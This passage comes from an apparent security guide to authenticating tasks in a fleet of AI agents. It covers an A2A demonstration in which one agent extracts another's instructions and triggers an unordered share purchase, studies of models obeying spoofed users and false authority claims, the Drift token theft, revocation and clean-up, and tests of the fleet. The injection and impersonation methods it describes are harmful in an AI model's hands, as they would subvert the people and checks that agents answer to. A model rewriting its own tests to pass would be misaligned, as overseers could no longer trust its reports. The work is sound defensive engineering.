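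The research assistant sent further messages in the same session before it delivered the news. In the first demonstration, it asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, it added supposed processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the final news summary.

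Palo Alto Networks states that this is not a flaw in A2A and that it has not seen the attack in the wild. Two demonstrations also do not establish how often the attack would work, and the company sells protection against such attacks. But the financial assistant's program had a clear design fault, because it let a reply to one request start a different action. Signed Agent Cards would not have helped, because they keep out impostors and the research assistant was not an impostor.

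In the example fleet, worker 17 could do the same to the planner. Suppose the planner asks it to run tests, and worker 17 replies that it needs build 498 on the live servers before it can finish. The planner's model might then create the deployment task itself. A worker's reply can therefore bring new work into the fleet, although it does not look like a task. The planner's program should accept only a result in a fixed format from worker 17. If worker 17 needs something done, it should have to create a task itself, which the workers would check against worker 17's rights.

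Palo Alto Networks recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. It also proposes that the client compare each incoming instruction with the user's original request and end the session if the subject changes. That comparison could expose a clumsy attack, but it depends on meaning, so an attacker can phrase the new instruction as part of the original request.

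### Moving the decision into ordinary code

The remedy is to let ordinary code establish the sender and apply the rules, and to give the model no part in either. In worker 80, the program would proceed like this:

1. Code verifies the task's signature, addressee, times and identifier, and checks that the creator may order this type of work. It refuses a task that fails, and the model never receives it.
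2. Code saves the verified creator, the type of task, the permitted resources and the person on whose behalf the planner is acting. This record stays outside the conversation, and no tool available to the model can change it.
3. Code passes the instruction to the model.
4. When the model requests a tool, code consults the record and decides whether this task permits that action.
5. Code puts every later message through the same checks, even one in a conversation that began with a genuine task.

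Step 2 would have stopped the impostor in Ash's new channel, because the record comes from the sender's credential and does not depend on the model's earlier context. Programmers can undo this protection by letting the model fill in a tool's "requested by" field, and the log will still show that the check ran and returned a valid result. Anyone who reviews the code should trace the sender's name from the rule back to its source, because if the name passes through the model's output, the model is still making the identity decision.

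Verifying the sender in code and then telling the model the result may not be enough. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such information. Each task contains a claim that may be true or false, for example that somebody has approved a $100 payment. The model sees the same text in both cases and chooses whether to request the payment. The table shows how often three models requested such an action when the claim was false.

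| Model | Unsigned claim | Claim with a verified identity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 0% |

Nemotron's requests also fell on true claims, by 56.7 percentage points, so the identity information made it less likely to act in general, not better at telling true claims from false ones. The other two models' behavior did not change. If an operator relied on a model's response to such labels, replacing the model would change the fleet's access rules without anybody editing them.

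It may even be worth hiding the sender's name from the model. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, hiding the subagents' labels from the orchestrator was the most consistently helpful of three defences. A worker seldom needs the planner's name to edit a file. If it does, code can add the name for information only.

Step 4 catches invalid requests that the model lets through. Zhu and colleagues gave models authorization proofs that were invalid, for example because they were out of date. Nemotron and Llama still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. A check in front of the tool blocked all of these requests, which Zhu and colleagues note is expected because the check rejects invalid proofs by design. The request rates are more useful because they show how much the check had to stop.

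The guarantee holds only if every path to the action passes through the check. If worker 80 can run commands and the password for the live servers is in a file on its machine, the model can deploy a build without calling the deployment tool. The deployment service, not the worker, should hold that password. Operators can detect a bypass by searching the live servers' own logs for deployments that have no matching decision in the check's records.

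Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the system. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, about 66% dealt with attacks on what an agent reads, and 4.7% with weaknesses in what it does through its tools.

### Will better models recognise impostors?

Models have become better at refusing injected orders, so an operator might reasonably expect the problem to disappear. A good model can also sometimes detect that a properly signed task makes no sense, which ordinary code cannot do.

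Edelman and colleagues tested six recent models with text that imitated a user's message inside a tool's result. They used the office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, and first measured how often each model obeyed a malicious order that really came from the user. That measurement provides the comparison that *TAMAS* lacks.

| Model | Obeyed the order from the false user | Obeyed it from the real user | First rate as a share of the second |
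|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

A share of 100% means that the false user had as much power over the model as the real one. When the real user gave these orders, Claude Opus 5 refused about 70% of them, more than any other model. But it refused them at nearly the same rate when the false user gave them, so its refusals depended on the order and not the sender. The older Claude Opus 4.8 was better at distinguishing the real user from the false one. When Edelman and colleagues used harmless orders in a simpler test, the false user succeeded more than 95% of the time with every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

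These tests favour the attacker, who could insert any text, including imitations of the markers between messages. A program that removes such imitations would make the attack harder. The attacker also posed as the user, not another agent. A worker that receives tasks in the "user" role would face much the same problem, though these tests did not measure this.

Training a model against known attacks may only shift its weakness to other attacks. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that imitates a user's style, but it remained vulnerable to text that imitates the markers. Their own defence, which is more promising, reads the model's internal signals to find the role the model has assigned to a passage and raises an alarm if the software recorded a different one. In their tests, it separated clean text from spoofed text almost perfectly. But it depends on ordinary code to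 record the true role, and an operator who rents a model on another company's servers usually cannot read the model's internal signals.

Stronger models do not consistently resist false authority among agents either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* measures how often an orchestrator keeps following a risky subagent after another subagent has contradicted it. In eight pairings of a stronger and a weaker model from the same maker, the stronger model did better in five and worse in three. Even the best performer, MiniMax-M3, kept following the risky subagent in 48% of cases.

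Suppose a future model recognises 99.9% of impostors. An attacker who can try once a minute would need 1,000 attempts on average:

1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 attempts, or about 17 hours

An attacker who must forge a signature has no practical chance of doing so in 17 hours or in 17 years. A language model, however, cannot recognise every impostor. If worker 17 copies the planner's usual wording and orders a routine deployment, its message can be identical to one the planner might have sent. The planner holds the private key and worker 17 does not, but the model cannot see that in the text. Better models are useful as a second line of defence against strange tasks, but they cannot replace the signature check.

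### The misled but genuine planner

Once code decides who sent each task, an intruder's best remaining target is the planner's model. Suppose a stranger sends a bug report that imitates an engineer's message and asks for a change to the shop program's password check that would let the stranger log in to any account. The planner's model mistakes the request for the engineer's and creates a task to edit the code. The planner's program then signs the task with the planner's valid key.

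The task passes every check worker 80 makes, even though nobody has impersonated an agent or stolen a key. The planner is limited in what it may order for the mailbox, but those limits keep the change off the live servers only until the next release.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed with one model, Llama, that a false claim can pass their check if a compromised signer has signed it properly. The check establishes who endorsed a claim and not whether it is true. They measure the protection by the smallest number of signers who could get a false claim accepted:

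authority cut = size of the smallest group whose signatures suffice

For the example fleet the number is one, because the planner's signature is enough. Requiring any two of three signers raises it to two, but this helps only if the signers fail independently. Two planners whose models read the same bug report might both follow it, as Doug and Mira both relied on the same Discord account. The second signature should come from a signer that does not read the report, such as an engineer who approves the change on a separate device. A test server could also sign, but its signature would prove only that the code passed its tests.

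*PCM* (2026) addresses another part of the problem by proposing messages that carry proof of their claims. Its agents hold no signing keys. Their tool calls go through a separate signing service that they cannot control, so a receiver can check what a tool returned without trusting the agent. If the planner told worker 80 that build 512 had passed its tests, worker 80 could check this against the signed result and detect a false statement. This check would not detect a harmful order that rests on true statements, such as an accurate description of the password code followed by a request to weaken it.

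This failure is also hard to detect, because the planner did create the task and its log records that. A record of what the planner's model read just before creating the task would reveal the attack, together with the engineer's answer that they never asked for the change.

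## Detecting an impostor, revoking its access and removing its tasks

When an engineer finds a strange change on a live server, the server's log may show only which worker made it. That worker was following a task, and to trace the change to the task's creator, the operators of the example fleet need records from every program that handled the task.

| Who keeps the record | What it contains | What an investigator can establish |
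|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A hash of each certificate, the agent's name, its machine and the time | Whether the certificate is genuine and which machine should be using it |
| Planner | Each task's identifier and parent, the person it is for, and what the model had just read | Whether the planner created the task, and why |
| Queue | The task's identifier, the program that added it, and that program's network address | Where the task came in |
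| Worker | The task's identifier, a hash of the certificate that came with it, and the result of every check | Who accepted the task and who refused it |
| Deployment service and other tools | The action, the worker and the task's identifier | What the task changed |

A task's parent is the earlier task or outside request that led to it. The parent should be one of the signed fields, since otherwise an intruder could attach a false task to a genuine request.

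SC Media compares two ways of logging an agent's work. One log entry records only a shared account and the interface it called, so nobody can find out whose request caused the action. The other records the agent, the person it acted for and the exact action, such as reading the balance of one account.

Intruders must not be able to edit any of these records. The logs should contain hashes of credentials, not the credentials themselves, because worker 17 reads log files.

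### Signs of an impostor

Each sign of an impostor also has at least one harmless explanation, so the operators need a way to tell them apart.

| Sign | Innocent cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| One identity is in use on two machines | An update started the new planner before the old one stopped | The new planner has its own certificate in the issuer's records, while a thief with a copied key uses the old one |
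| A task has no parent | An engineer entered it by hand, or the planner crashed before writing to its log | The engineer confirms it, or the planner restarted at that moment |
| The planner orders an unusual type of task | A new project has started | The person named on the task confirms the request through another channel |
| The planner creates tasks at an unusual rate | It is working through a backlog after an outage | The extra tasks are all in the planner's log |
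| Workers reject signatures | An update changed the order of the signed fields | The rejections began with the update and affect every task |

A rate alarm detects an impostor only if they add many tasks. If the planner's 30 tasks a minute arrive at random, the number in any one minute will usually be between 19 and 41. An impostor who adds another 30 a minute will stand out almost at once, but one who adds a single task an hour will not, because the daily total already varies by several hundred. Operators can still find those tasks by looking for ones that are missing from the planner's log. If crashes and manual work also leave one legitimate task in 10,000 out of the log, operators will have about four innocent cases a day to look into, few enough to check every one.

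A network address is weak evidence of whether a request comes from an impostor. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) lists addresses that attackers used, but warns that an address alone may not indicate a break-in. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who ran agents inside a victim's cloud systems, so their requests came from legitimate addresses.

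### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 a thief used stolen OAuth tokens to pose as Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, and copy data from hundreds of companies. Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft and used OAuth tokens to connect to its customers' other systems, such as the customer database Salesforce. Some of the tokens were refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

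The dates below come from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that was one of the victims.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion into Salesloft's systems begins |
| March to June | The intruder copies code from Salesloft's GitHub account, and later takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment |
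| 8 August | The theft of data from Salesforce begins, on Google's earliest date |
| 9 August | The thief reads email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift |
| 12 August | The thief enters Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
| 17 August | The thief exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
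| 28 August | Google confirms that the thief also had tokens for Drift's email connection |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Google analyst Austin Larsen later said there were at least 700 victims, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. So 700 is a fairly reliable estimate of how many organisations were exposed, but a less reliable one of how many lost data.

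On 20 August, Salesloft notified customers of a security issue but did not explain how it had found the problem. It asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not tell them about the token theft. Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own systems until three days later.

Salesloft publishes the IP addresses that Drift connects from, and considers any successful login with Drift's tokens from another address suspect. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from an unlisted address four and a half days before the main export, so checking logins against the list would have exposed the thief then. The export took just over three minutes, too little time for almost anyone to notice it and revoke a token. The thief then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs.

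The identity company Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Salesforce refused a stolen Drift token that someone tried to use. Okta found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing of the theft, so an alert on refused tokens might have warned it sooner. Okta also recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a private key. Its own products support DPoP, but an intruder in Drift's cloud environment might have been able to take the keys too.

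According to the FBI, the mass revocation on 20 August ended the thief's access through Drift to the victims' Salesforce systems. But CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, and eight more days passed before Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in the service that had issued it.

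Larsen and colleagues think the thief mainly wanted more credentials and was searching the stolen data for cloud keys and passwords. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the text of its support cases. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

### How many tasks a thief can create

The damage from a stolen credential depends on how long the thief can use it. Suppose a thief has stolen the planner's means of renewing its credentials, and each token lasts an hour. The thief can create tasks until the operators notice, and then until they stop the renewals. The last token still works after that until it expires:

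tasks = r × (D + R + L)

Here r is the number of tasks the thief creates a minute, D the minutes to detection, R the minutes from detection to revocation, and L the minutes left on the last token. In the worst case, the thief renewed just before the revocation and L is the token's full life. The workers are assumed not to check for revoked tokens. If the thief instead has one token and no way to renew it, the limit is:

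tasks = r × L

With r = 30 and R = 10, the totals are:

| Detection (D) | Token life left (L) | Thief can renew | Thief has one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 3,900 | 1,800 |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,250 | 150 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 600 | 150 |

Shorter token lifetimes almost eliminate the danger from a thief with a single token. Against a thief who can renew tokens, they remove less than half of the danger, because the thief still has 70 minutes before revocation. Cutting a minute from D, R or L prevents 30 tasks, so operators can start with whichever is easiest to shorten. That is usually L, because it is a setting, while faster detection requires alarms and someone on call to respond.

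An hour is also an optimistic value for D. The Drift thief copied data for at least ten days. Biometric Update reports that an attacker got an exposed agent at METR to reveal its language model API key, then used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the usage at an estimated $600,000.

Operators can also mistake a password change for revocation. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that tricked people into granting it refresh tokens for their Microsoft accounts. The tokens still worked after a password change and stayed valid for weeks or months unless somebody explicitly revoked them or a policy required the user to consent again.

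The operators can also lower r by limiting how many tasks the planner may order. The example fleet's rules allow it 40 editing and testing tasks a minute, and it normally orders 30, so a thief can add only ten a minute without crowding out the planner's own tasks and drawing attention. That cuts the worst total in the table from 3,900 to 1,300.

The totals grow if workers create further tasks. Suppose each false task leads to three more, and each of those to another three:

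1 + 3 + 3² = 13

The 3,900 tasks become 50,700, and even the 600 become 7,800. The workers create the later generations under their own names, so these tasks can keep appearing after the thief has lost access. Limits on who may create tasks can greatly reduce these totals. Under the example fleet's rules, an editing task can create up to five test runs and a test run can't create any tasks, so the multiplier is at most 6. Without a limit on the number of generations, the total can grow indefinitely.

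### Revocation lists, online checks and short lifetimes

Revoking a credential ends its validity before it expires. The services that rely on the credential need a way to receive that information, and there are three common ones.

| Method | How a worker finds out | Delay | If the issuer cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | It downloads a signed list of revoked certificates, for example every 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | It can use its last list, which gets older |
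| Online check | It asks the issuer about the certificate before accepting a task | Seconds at most | It gets no answer |
| Short lifetime | It does not find out, and the certificate soon expires | The certificate's remaining life | It can accept tasks until the planner's certificate expires |

If the delay is shorter than L, it replaces L in the exposure formula. With one-hour certificates and a list every five minutes, the thief who can renew creates at most 2,250 tasks, the same as with five-minute certificates and no list. An online check lowers this to 2,100. Preventing those 150 tasks hardly justifies making every worker depend on the issuer for every task, but one false deployment can do great harm. The fleet makes at most four deployments an hour, so the deployment service could check each one online with almost no extra load. For everything else, a list seems the better choice.

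A list of individual revoked certificates doesn't stop a thief who can still renew, because the new certificate isn't on the list. The operators therefore have to stop the renewals before they publish the list, for instance by deleting the registration entry that the thief's process matches. They can also publish a cut-off time, so that workers refuse any planner certificate issued before 13:10. This covers every certificate the thief obtained earlier, including any that the operators don't know about. The cut-off doesn't help if the thief has the issuer's signing key and can choose the issue dates.

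The operators should decide before an outage what workers do when they cannot reach the issuer. As with the shared list of task identifiers, accepting everything would give an intruder a reason to cause an outage. But if workers refuse everything, a 20-minute outage holds up 600 tasks, and anyone who can cause an outage can stop the fleet. The rule can depend on the task. Workers could keep running tests with a revocation list up to 15 minutes old, while the deployment service refuses every change until it can check again. The signature on each list must cover a date and a serial number, because otherwise an intruder could give workers a list from before the revocation. A worker whose list is getting old should raise an alarm, although the usual cause will be a network fault.

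A credential that works at many companies is harder to revoke, as the Drift theft showed. Okta promotes a standard, IPSIE, under which one service could immediately warn the others of a theft and revoke a token in all of them. Okta announced the project with other members of the OpenID Foundation and has a commercial interest in its adoption, but the delays in August 2025 are good evidence that such a standard is needed. By November, attackers had compromised another supplier of customer management software, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025).

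### Why accepted tasks survive revocation

Suppose worker 80 accepts a false task at 13:05 and the operators revoke the planner's certificate at 13:10. Worker 80 continues the task because revocation affects only future signature checks, and it checked the signature only once, when the task arrived. It now edits files with its own credential, which is still valid.

The same applies to everything the task has started. If worker 80 has ordered tests from worker 81, that order has worker 80's valid signature. If worker 80 has scheduled a job for midnight, the scheduler will start the job under the scheduler's own name. SC Media writes that many systems store an agent's permissions when a task begins, so the agent keeps those permissions even after someone withdraws them.

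The fleet therefore needs a way to cancel tasks as well as credentials. Each task can carry the identifier of the outside request that started its delegation chain, in a signed field that every descendant copies. Operators can put that identifier on a cancellation list, which is checked by the code that screens each tool call and by the scheduler before it starts a job. A false task with no genuine request behind it goes on the list under its own identifier. The check has to come before every action, because a three-hour task checked only at the start could keep running after it was cancelled.

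### The clean-up, in order

The order of the steps matters because each one prevents the thief, or a task the thief left behind, from undoing the next.

1. Stop intake. Close every route on the inventory and make the deployment service refuse all changes, since tasks that workers have already accepted are still running. Keep a copy of the queue as evidence. In the exposure example, operators who do this within a minute of detection hold the thief to 30 × 61 = 1,830 tasks instead of 3,900, even if revocation takes much longer. The price is that honest work stops too, and that the thief may notice. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while, but that is a poor choice when the intruder's tasks can change live servers.

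2. Revoke. End the thief's ability to renew, then the certificates and tokens already issued, including any that the thief got by exchanging others. If the thief controls a machine, disconnect it from the network without wiping it.

3. Find the descendants. Begin with every task that carries the planner's signature but has no entry in the planner's log. Add all tasks that name one of these as their parent, then the children of those, until a search finds nothing new. With 1,830 false tasks and the multiplier of 13, there would be 23,790. The planner also created about 1,830 honest tasks in the same 61 minutes, so deleting everything it signed would destroy a lot of good work. If the thief could write to the planner's log, the operators have to treat all 3,660 as suspect.

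4. Cancel queued and scheduled tasks, and stop the running ones. A queued task in this fleet expires after two minutes, but a scheduled job can wait for months. Operators should look in the scheduler itself and on each worker's machine, because an agent with command-line access can start background programs that no central schedule lists. A task halfway through a database change may need to reach a safe stopping point before somebody ends it.

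5. Undo the effects. Compare the live servers and the code with the last version from before the first false task, and restore them from there. Engineers should do this by hand or with a separate recovery account, because the workers may still be following bad instructions. They cannot take back an email or recover copied data. Any secret that a false task could have read counts as stolen, like the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases.

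6. Reissue keys. Create new keys on clean machines after closing the gap that let the thief in, and replace every secret that the thief might have seen. Then reopen the routes one at a time, beginning with tasks that can do little harm. Cloudflare reconnected its outside services in this way, each with new secrets and stricter controls.

If operators issue new keys early to get the fleet working again, a leftover job on the planner's machine could steal the new key within minutes, and they would have to start over. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which meant giving it new tokens. It took Drift offline more than two weeks later, on 5 September, and Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the end of the intrusion to that day. There is no public evidence that the thief took any of the new tokens, but customers who reconnected at once were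 trusting a system that nobody had finished examining.

Investigators will also need older logs than most teams expect. The intruder was in Salesloft's systems for five months before the mass revocation, so a team that deletes its fleet's logs after 30 days could not have traced such a theft back to its start.

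## Testing whether the fleet rejects impostors

The operators of the example fleet can test their defences by sending the fleet false tasks. Each task should be harmless if a worker accepts it, such as writing one line to a test file or deploying a dummy program that nobody uses.

### The acceptance test

| False task offered | What should refuse it | Expected log entry | What a pass does not show |
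|---|---|---|---|
| No credential: an unsigned task, sent through every route in the inventory | The worker's check for missing fields, or an earlier check on the route | "Signature missing", with the route and network address | That there are no unlisted routes |
| Another agent's token: worker 17 presents the planner's token | The queue | "Sender lacks the key for this token" | That the planner's private key is safe |
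| Changed field: a genuine task with one signed field altered, repeated for each field | The worker's signature check | "Bad signature" | That the signature covers everything the worker will read |
| Repeated task: a copy of an accepted task, sent to the same worker and then to another | The shared list of identifiers | "Identifier already used" | That a retry under a new identifier will not repeat the work |
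| Wrong addressee: a task for the workers on call, delivered to a worker outside that pool | The worker's addressee check | "Addressed to another pool" | That the planner names the right addressee |
| Expired key: a new task signed with an old certificate | The worker's certificate check | "Certificate expired" | That every worker's clock is right |
| Revoked key: a task signed with a revoked certificate that has not expired | The worker's revocation list, or the deployment service's online check | "Certificate revoked" | That tasks accepted before the revocation have stopped |
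| Widened authority: worker 17 orders a deployment under its own name | The worker's rule check | "No rule permits this task" | That the permitted tasks are harmless |
| Claimed identity in text: worker 17 orders a test run, and the text says the planner wants a deployment | The deployment service | "A test task does not permit deployment" | That the model ignores false claims about the tests themselves |
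| Older interface: an unsigned task in A2A's 0.3 format | The worker's version check or signature check | "Version refused" or "signature missing" | That a machine started from an old image has the same check |

Before each test, the testers should send a worker a genuine version of the task and confirm that the worker carries it out. Suppose an update deletes the issuer's public key from worker 80. The worker can no longer verify any signature, so it refuses the unsigned, altered and expired tasks and appears to pass. Only the genuine task reveals the fault. The testers should send another genuine task after the test, in case the false one crashed the worker.

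Each false task should have only one fault, and the log should record that fault as the reason for the refusal. If a task expires after two minutes and a copy arrives four minutes after the original, the worker refuses the copy as expired without checking the list of used identifiers. The copy tests that list only if it arrives before the task expires.

A claim of identity in the task's text needs a different test. Worker 17 is allowed to order tests while it is editing code, so the receiving worker should accept the task, but the deployment service should refuse the deployment. If the receiving worker's language model ignores the claim, it never requests a deployment, and the service's check goes untested. Testers can replace the model with a script that always makes the request, as Dantuluri and Sundi did with LangGraph. Two of their attacks on their own broker are also worth copying. One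 used a token derived from a revoked token, and the other used a token with a malformed limit. The second matters because a service that skips limits it cannot read would grant more than the issuer intended.

If a false task disappears without a log entry, testers shouldn't count this as a pass, because the task may still be waiting somewhere. *PCM* similarly classifies claims between agents as proven, failed or unproven. The protocol also comes with 187 conformance vectors, which are fixed inputs, each with a required result. Operators can store their false tasks in the same way so that test runs are comparable.

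### Who should test, and when

The people who built the checks should not be the only ones to test them. A programmer who forgot to include the addressee in the signed data will probably also forget to test it. Another team or an outside firm should design the false tasks and have the same access as an ordinary worker, since a rogue process would have that access too.

The fleet's own agents should not write the tests or be able to edit them. The workers maintain the company's software, so if the tests are part of that software, worker 17 could change an expected result from "refused" to "accepted".

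Tests that need a valid signature from the planner, such as the one with a revoked key, should run on a copy of the fleet with its own issuer, so that nobody has to use the live planner's key. The other tests should run on both the copy and the live fleet, because their settings may differ.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new route, product or connection to another company | All of them, through that route |
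| An update to the worker, the queue or the A2A software | All of them |
| A change to the signed fields | Changed field, with every field |
| A new issuer key or registration entry | Expired key, revoked key and another agent's token |
| A change to the rules for creating tasks | Widened authority and claimed identity in text |
| A new language model or new standing instructions | Claimed identity in text, with the model and with the script |
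| Recovery from a backup, or an emergency repair | All of them, because either can bring back an old fault |

Testing a sample of workers is risky. Suppose one of the 200 workers missed an update and doesn't check signatures. If the testers choose 20 workers at random, they have a 90% chance of missing it. They would have to test 190 to reduce that chance to 5%, so they may as well test them all.

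An automatic test could deliver one unsigned task directly to each worker every day. This would add 200 messages to the 43,200 daily tasks, and the logs should contain 200 refusals. If one is missing, the operators can see which worker's check is off.

### How to read a result of no acceptances

Suppose the testers offer n false tasks of one kind and the fleet accepts none. If the true acceptance rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

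(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, so the bound is:

3 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000015, or 1.5 in 100,000

This bound gives little assurance against guessing. At the rate it allows, an attacker who could send 1,000 forgeries a second would succeed after 67 seconds on average. Assurance has to come from the length of the tag instead.

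The bound also applies only to the kind of forgery tested. It does not cover an attacker who has a key and does not need to guess, or one who can present the victim's identity, as in the one attack that got past the broker. It also does not cover an unlisted route, which might accept every task no matter how many forgeries the queue has refused.

Sending the same unsigned task 1,000 times reveals little more than sending it once, because ordinary code usually gives the same answer each time. Repetition helps when chance affects the outcome. Suppose that when two copies of a task arrive at the same moment, both are accepted once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 100 attempts would miss this fault about 90% of the time, and a test with 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. Language models' answers also vary between attempts. If a model refuses 100 false claims of authority out of 100, its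 failure rate could still be about 3%, and higher for claims with different wording.

### What a formal proof establishes

No test can try every message in every order. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to examine every possible run of a model, which is an exact description of the protocol and the attacker. Two widely used programs for this, ProVerif and Tamarin, normally assume an attacker who controls the network and can read, change, replay or block any message, but cannot break the encryption.

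To verify the example fleet's protocol, a specialist would state the guarantee for workers as a property of events:

Accepted(planner, worker, task) at time i ⇒ Created(planner, worker, task) at some time j < i

The property requires every accepted task to have an earlier creation that matches it, which is Lowe's non-injective agreement. Also requiring that no two acceptances match the same creation would make the agreement injective. The program may prove a property for every run of the model, find a counterexample (a sequence of steps that violates the property), or run indefinitely without an answer. These models usually record the order of events but not the time between them, so a proof would probably not cover the fleet's 120-second limit.

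A protocol can satisfy both properties and still be useless, because workers that refuse every task never accept a false one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses Tamarin to prove that the intended transaction can take place. The genuine task in the acceptance test serves the same purpose.

One of their cases concerns x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web resources. For payments on the Cardano blockchain, the specification lets a server deliver the resource while the payment awaits confirmation. Tamarin found a run in which the blockchain cancelled the payment after the server had delivered. Jiang and colleagues changed one step so that an unconfirmed payment led to a refusal. Tamarin then proved that confirmation always came before delivery and that a confirmed payment still led to delivery.

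A proof depends on its assumptions, and the operators have to check those separately.

| Assumption in the proof | How it could be false in the example fleet | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sign without the private key | A programmer wrote a faulty signing method | Use a standard library and have someone review the code |
| Only the planner has its key | A loose SPIRE entry also gives worker 17 the planner's identity | Ask for the planner's identity from a worker process |
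| The model includes every route | The web page accepts unsigned tasks | Close all listed routes and see whether tasks still arrive |
| The shared list accepts each identifier once | Two copies arrive together and both pass | Deliver many pairs of copies at the same moment |
| The code does what the model describes | One worker runs without the signature check | Run the acceptance test on all 200 workers |

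*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared protocol specifications with real software and found that software can be either less or more secure than a model of it suggests. MCP's specification requires servers to clean the output of tools, but its reference software did not, and all five hidden instructions tested got through. A proof that relied on the specification would have missed this. In another case, the paper's model of MCP failed a check on sessions, but the software passed because the underlying web connection supplied the missing protection.

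### A flaw in the choice of addressee

Formal analysis can find flaws that the acceptance test would miss. The University of Stuttgart's *Audience Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers found while analysing OpenID Federation, a protocol for establishing trust between login services. It also affected OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins, and FAPI 2.0, which banks and health services use.

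In these protocols, a program can prove its identity to a server by signing a short statement that names the server as its audience. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) traces an impersonation attack to the source of that name. Many standards let the program use an address that the server publishes, and a dishonest server can publish an honest server's address. The program then signs a statement that is valid at the honest server, and the dishonest server can use it to pose as the program there. DPoP does not prevent this, because the impostor poses as the program from the start.

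The honest server's audience check works correctly throughout. The error is in the program that chose the audience name and needs to be fixed there. Under the draft by Würtele and colleagues, programs are to use only the server's verified identifier as the audience. If a server does not accept that identifier, the program should preferably use a different key for each server.

The example fleet would have this fault if its planner took workers' names from their Agent Cards without checking them. Worker 17 could publish a card with worker 80's name, receive a task signed for worker 80, and pass it on. So the testers should also give the planner a card with a false name and confirm that it refuses to sign a task for that name.

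The university dates the discovery to summer 2025, but IETF's *JWT Client Auth Updates* (2026) records that the researchers disclosed it to a working group in January 2025. The university also says a successful analysis proves that attacks are mathematically impossible, even ones nobody can yet imagine, but this is true only within the model. According to the same announcement, the Stuttgart model has repeatedly revealed new attacks on protocols already analysed with other models.

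### What the analyses of agent protocols found

A2A lets a worker keep the history of a conversation in a "context", which later tasks can draw on. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that version 1.0 does not give a context an owner. A properly authenticated client that knows a context's identifier can add a task to another client's conversation. It may receive answers based on that conversation, and its messages can influence the other client's later tasks. Software that follows the specification exactly can still allow this unauthorized task creation, even though the client uses its own identity. A fleet that uses contexts therefore needs an extra acceptance test in which worker 17 sends a permitted task with the identifier of the planner's context.

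Lotfi and colleagues report 11 flaws that remain even when every party follows the rules and turns on every optional protection. In one, A2A identifies only the agent that made the latest request, so an agent further down a delegation chain cannot tell who started it. Another lets an agent advertise skills it does not have, even on a signed Agent Card.

Lotfi and colleagues checked these three flaws with Alloy and TLA+, two languages for describing systems so that a program can search for violations. The program found a violation in each case, and adding the missing protection removed it. They did not use ProVerif because its usual attacker interferes with the network, while the attacker they studied is a legitimate participant who obeys the protocol. An operator who reads that a protocol is "formally verified" should therefore ask which attacker the model included. They reported the two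 most serious flaws to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

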